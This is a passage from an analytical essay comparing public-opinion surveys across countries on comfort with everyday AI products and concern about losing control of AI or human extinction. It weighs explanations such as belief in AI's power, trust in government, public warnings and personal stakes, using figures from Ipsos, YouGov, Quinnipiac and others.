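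Another question in the same 2023 survey points the other way. About 64% of people in the keen countries agreed that the revolution in digital technology would undermine and destroy democratic freedoms, compared with 56% in the least keen. That is what one would expect if people in the keen countries thought technology more powerful in general. It is also what one would expect if they were readier to agree with statements. (All these averages are calculated from Bricker's country figures.)

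### Confidence in response

According to protection motivation theory, which the American psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, people judge how serious and how likely a danger is, and separately judge whether anything can be done about it. A person can therefore think a kitchen fire quite likely and still enjoy cooking, because there is an extinguisher under the sink.

Applied to AI, the idea is that people who trust their government to deal with an escaped system can believe the threat is real and still view AI products favorably, while the same threat should put off people who lack that trust. Countries with high comfort and high concern should therefore also have high confidence in their government, and among equally worried countries, the more confident ones should be more comfortable with AI.

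Ipsos has asked about this confidence since 2023, in the same survey as its question about the threat. In 2025 it also asked whether people were personally prepared to deal with such a system.

| Country | Confident in the government's response, 2023 | Confident, 2025 | Personally prepared, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| Indonesia | 65 | 68 | 49 |
| Malaysia | 57 | 61 | 53 |
| Singapore | 60 | 61 | 41 |
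| South Korea | 49 | 55 | 38 |
| Thailand | 55 | 53 | 58 |
| United States | 46 | 47 | 30 |
| Great Britain | 45 | 40 | 22 |
| Sweden | 40 | 43 | 15 |
| Mexico | 41 | 36 | 29 |
| France | 31 | 32 | 12 |
| Peru | 35 | 31 | 29 |
| 30-country average | 43 | 44 | 29 |

Confidence is a very stable feature of countries. The correlation between the 2023 and 2025 figures across all 30 is +0.94, although Ireland rose by nine points and South Africa by seven. (The correlations in this discussion of confidence are calculated from Bricker's figures for the two years.)

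The explanation works well for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where comfort, concern and confidence are all high.

Confidence in government explains the pattern badly almost everywhere else. Malaysia and Peru are nearly identical in comfort and in concern, but Malaysians are about twice as likely to be confident in their government. Mexicans and Americans are equally concerned, but Americans like AI products far less, even though their confidence is 11 points higher. Mexico, Peru, South Africa and Türkiye average 67% on comfort and 68% on concern, but only 39% on confidence, which is slightly below the average confidence in the eleven countries that like AI products least. People can evidently like AI and fear losing control of it without being confident in their government.

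Changes over time don't support the explanation either. Between 2024 and 2025, changes in confidence had almost no correlation with changes in concern (−0.01), although concern should have fallen where confidence rose if confidence made the danger seem smaller. In South Korea, confidence rose by 11 points, more than anywhere else, and concern rose by six. The explanation could still hold if confidence protects comfort without reducing concern.

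The Korean rise probably had little to do with AI. South Koreans had elected a new president in June 2025, after the previous one lost office for declaring martial law, and their confidence in the government's response rose for all ten threats in the survey. Across the 30 countries, confidence in the government's response to an escaped AI system also correlates at +0.94 with confidence in its response to hackers. Bricker's question therefore seems to measure how people feel about their government in general, and very little that is specific to AI.

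Surprisingly, 64% of Indians and 58% of Thais said they were personally prepared for a defence system that threatens humanity, though it's hard to see what a private person could do to get ready for one. Some of this may reflect general self-assurance or a habit of giving positive answers. In countries where people feel more prepared, they also tend to worry more (a correlation of +0.54). The correlation falls to +0.27 without the four Southeast Asian countries, but that is because of India, and without India as well it is +0.59. Perhaps people who take a danger seriously are the ones who think about how they would cope.

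These questions give some idea of what people have in mind when they call the threat real. On average, 44% thought their government could respond effectively to an escaped AI system, compared with 47% for hackers and 43% for a nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world. Many respondents are presumably picturing a malfunctioning weapon that the army then shoots down, whereas researchers who write about losing control of a superintelligence generally picture something no government could stop. In Indonesia, 79% see a real threat and 68% are confident in their government's response, so at least 47% must hold both views (79 + 68 − 100). A good part of Indonesian concern may therefore be about a serious accident, which is easier to reconcile with liking chatbots than a belief in human extinction would be.

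### Public warnings

Few people work out for themselves that AI could cause human extinction. They hear the argument from a film, a friend or the news, and then decide whether to believe it. Because the argument is about future systems, hearing it needn't change how people feel about using a translation app. If the worry spreads this way, people should be more worried in countries where the argument gets more coverage, even if they are equally comfortable with everyday AI. A surge in warnings should also raise concern while leaving comfort about the same.

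In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines about extinction were enough to change people's answers, which supports the first step. Quinnipiac University Poll and YouGov also seem to find the idea natural, since both presented their September 2026 results as a response to that month's warnings.

Those warnings were close to a natural experiment. *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in the week before 17 September, the heads of some of the biggest AI companies called for action on the risks, and President Donald Trump vehemently opposed it. The result was what Karadeglija calls a "heated global debate".

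#### The United States

In Quinnipiac's poll at the end of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Both figures had changed little since March, even after six months of AI news that ended with company leaders discussing the end of humanity. The warnings explanation predicts this stability in comfort with everyday AI. The poll is less useful for testing what it predicts about concern, because Quinnipiac gives no March figure for worry about human survival.

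YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups live in the same country and almost certainly encountered the same story, but only liberals became more worried. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their change alone would add roughly five points to the national figure (0.25 × 19).

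Hearing a warning is therefore not enough. Who gives it and who dismisses it probably matter too, and Republicans had a president who dismissed it. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The Associated Press, in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), reports a similar gap in October, when about three quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But the YouGov comparison covers three years, so all this may not be an effect of September. Liberals may have become more worried gradually, and as much because of their opinion of technology companies as because of any argument about extinction.

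Concern about catastrophic risk can't depend on trusting the people who warn of it, either. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 47% of the sample must therefore have been concerned while distrusting the leaders who had just given the warning. They may have got the idea elsewhere, or they may have found a boss believable when he said his own product was dangerous.

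#### Britain

A rise in concern is hard to measure in Britain because concern is already high. In a December YouGov poll of 1,287 adults, taken before the September warnings, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity and 20% were not. If a week of warnings persuaded a quarter of that 20%, the total would rise by five points, not much more than the usual margin of error. The share who were "very concerned", 29%, can rise much further and would be the better figure to follow.

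YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings, but the growing worry it describes is about AI's impact in general. Some of that growth probably came earlier. Ipsos (2026) reported in September that anxiety about technology in Britain had reached record levels. Its figures came from a preview of a survey due out at the end of the month, so Ipsos had probably done much of the interviewing before the warnings.

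#### Countries with less coverage

The Ipsos security survey is the best available tracking of concern in the rest of the world. Average concern about an escaped AI defence system rose by four points in 2026, the largest increase since Ipsos added the question. Ipsos ran the 2023 and 2025 surveys between about 20 September and the first week of October. If it kept to that timetable in 2026, the interviews began within about ten days of the warnings. Concern about hacking and disinformation hardly changed, so the cause of the increase must have been specific to AI.

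The rise in concern can't have been confined to English-speaking countries. Only six of the 30 countries are English-speaking (leaving aside Singapore, India and South Africa, where English is one language among several). For those six alone to lift the average by four points, concern would have had to rise by about 20 points in each (4 × 30 / 6), to around 80%. Even if it had risen in all fifteen Western countries and nowhere else, the rise would have had to be eight points in each. It is much more likely that concern also rose in parts of Asia and Latin America. Either the warnings also persuaded people there, or people were reacting to something else, such as the growing abilities of AI systems.

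Warnings explain the ranking of countries least well. Indonesians were already well ahead of Americans when Ipsos first asked the question in 2023. The best-known warning of that year, a single sentence about extinction signed by the heads of several AI companies, was published in English in May, so it would be surprising if more Indonesians than Americans had heard about it.

The combination of comfort and worry in Indonesia is slightly less odd given that Ipsos's sample there leans towards urban, educated or affluent people, who are more likely both to use AI products and to follow international news. They could easily have seen both promotion of AI and warnings about it. News coverage may also help explain why people in English-speaking countries worry more than continental Europeans, but testing this would require counting the news stories in each country.

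### Different stakes

Everyday attitudes to AI have a lot to do with what a person stands to gain or lose. A Nigerian shopkeeper who gets free legal advice from a chatbot has gained, while a translator in Lyon whose rates have halved has lost. But human extinction would be equally bad for both, and neither would be compensated for the risk. If people form their views this way, income, occupation and public services should predict comfort with AI products and have little bearing on fear of catastrophe.

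Morning Consult's suggestion that white-collar workers in rich countries fear for their jobs is a version of this idea, though it covers only attitudes to everyday AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed in October, reasoned in a similar way. His main worry about AI was a personal one, that he would lose his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up a danger shared by everybody, citing a film in which robots kill everyone, and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

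Several findings fit the idea that comfort and worry have separate causes. In the Clearer Thinking survey, Americans' income and education were not significantly related to their overall worry, and across countries comfort and concern changed independently of each other. Separate causes would also explain why Britons and Swedes can be equally unenthusiastic about AI products but differ in how much they worry about losing control of AI.

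Comfort with AI products and concern about catastrophe are clearly positively correlated across countries, and national income and democracy predict both attitudes in the same direction. Separate causes should produce no such correlation. Different stakes can explain why dislike of AI products doesn't automatically turn into fear of catastrophe, but not why the countries that like AI products more are also more worried. Something else must explain that, perhaps belief in AI's power or the kind of people in the samples.

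People can also weigh the risk of catastrophe against AI's benefits. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Far more than 30% were concerned about human survival, so many concerned people must have been willing to let development continue at some pace. They may have thought the danger remote or wanted the medicines AI could help develop. Age could also alter the stakes, since a 25-year-old has more years to lose than a 75-year-old. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than those 60 or older.

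#### Fear of AI in six occupations

In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) examine why countries differ in their everyday fears about AI. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI taking on the work of doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

In Dong and colleagues' model, people fear AI in a job more when the psychological traits they think the job requires differ more from those they think AI could have. Countries differ because their people expect different traits in a judge or a priest, and because they disagree about how far AI could have those traits. The team preregistered this prediction, and the data supported it. Fears about occupations therefore follow the same pattern across individuals and across countries. For comfort and catastrophic worry,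 the individual and country patterns seem to run in opposite directions, which suggests that the same model won't explain both.

The model is hard to extend to fear of extinction for two reasons. First, extinction isn't a job, so it has no required traits for AI to fall short of. Second, and more seriously, a lack of ability makes an AI doctor more frightening but an escaped AI less frightening. Believing that AI has more potential should therefore reduce fear of AI doctors and increase fear of losing control.

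One could still adapt the model by treating skill and concern for people as separate traits. In an invented example that scores each trait from 0 to 10, people in both countries think a doctor needs 8 for skill and 7 for concern for people.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill people credit AI with | 8 | 5 |
| Care for people they credit AI with | 5 | 5 |
| Mismatch for a doctor | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
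| Fear of losing control (skill × shortfall in care) | 8 × 2 = 16 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

People in country A fear AI doctors less and losing control more, and the countries differ only in how skilful people think AI is. That difference would reproduce the contrast between Indonesia and Sweden, and it is another form of belief in AI's power. Multiplying the last row is a guess about how the two judgements combine, and it goes well beyond anything Dong and colleagues tested. They were interested in everyday uses and hoped to help developers design and present AI to suit different cultures. Such advice could make AI doctors more welcome in a country without reducing worry about catastrophe there.

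### Fitting the explanations to the countries

Each explanation fits some countries well and others poorly. The explanations could also work together. Indonesians, for instance, may think AI is powerful, trust their government to contain it, and have read the warnings.

| Explanation | Country patterns that fit | Country patterns that don't fit | Data that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
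| Belief in AI's power | High comfort and high concern in Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore; no clear link among sceptical countries | Almost equal worry about AI weapons and hacking tools in keen and sceptical countries | How capable people in each country expect AI to become, apart from whether they expect it to do good |
| Confidence in response | Comfort, concern and confidence all high in Southeast Asia | High comfort and concern with low or middling confidence in Peru, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye | Whether worried people who trust their government like AI more than worried people who don't |
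| Public warnings | More concern in English-speaking countries than in continental Europe; the worldwide rise in 2026 | Indonesia's lead over the United States since 2023 | Country figures from before and after September 2026, with a count of news coverage and a question on whether people had heard the warnings |
| Different stakes | Equal comfort but unequal concern in Britain and Sweden; unrelated changes in the two attitudes | The positive link between comfort and concern; income and democracy predicting both | Comfort and concern among people in the same country whose jobs AI does and doesn't threaten |
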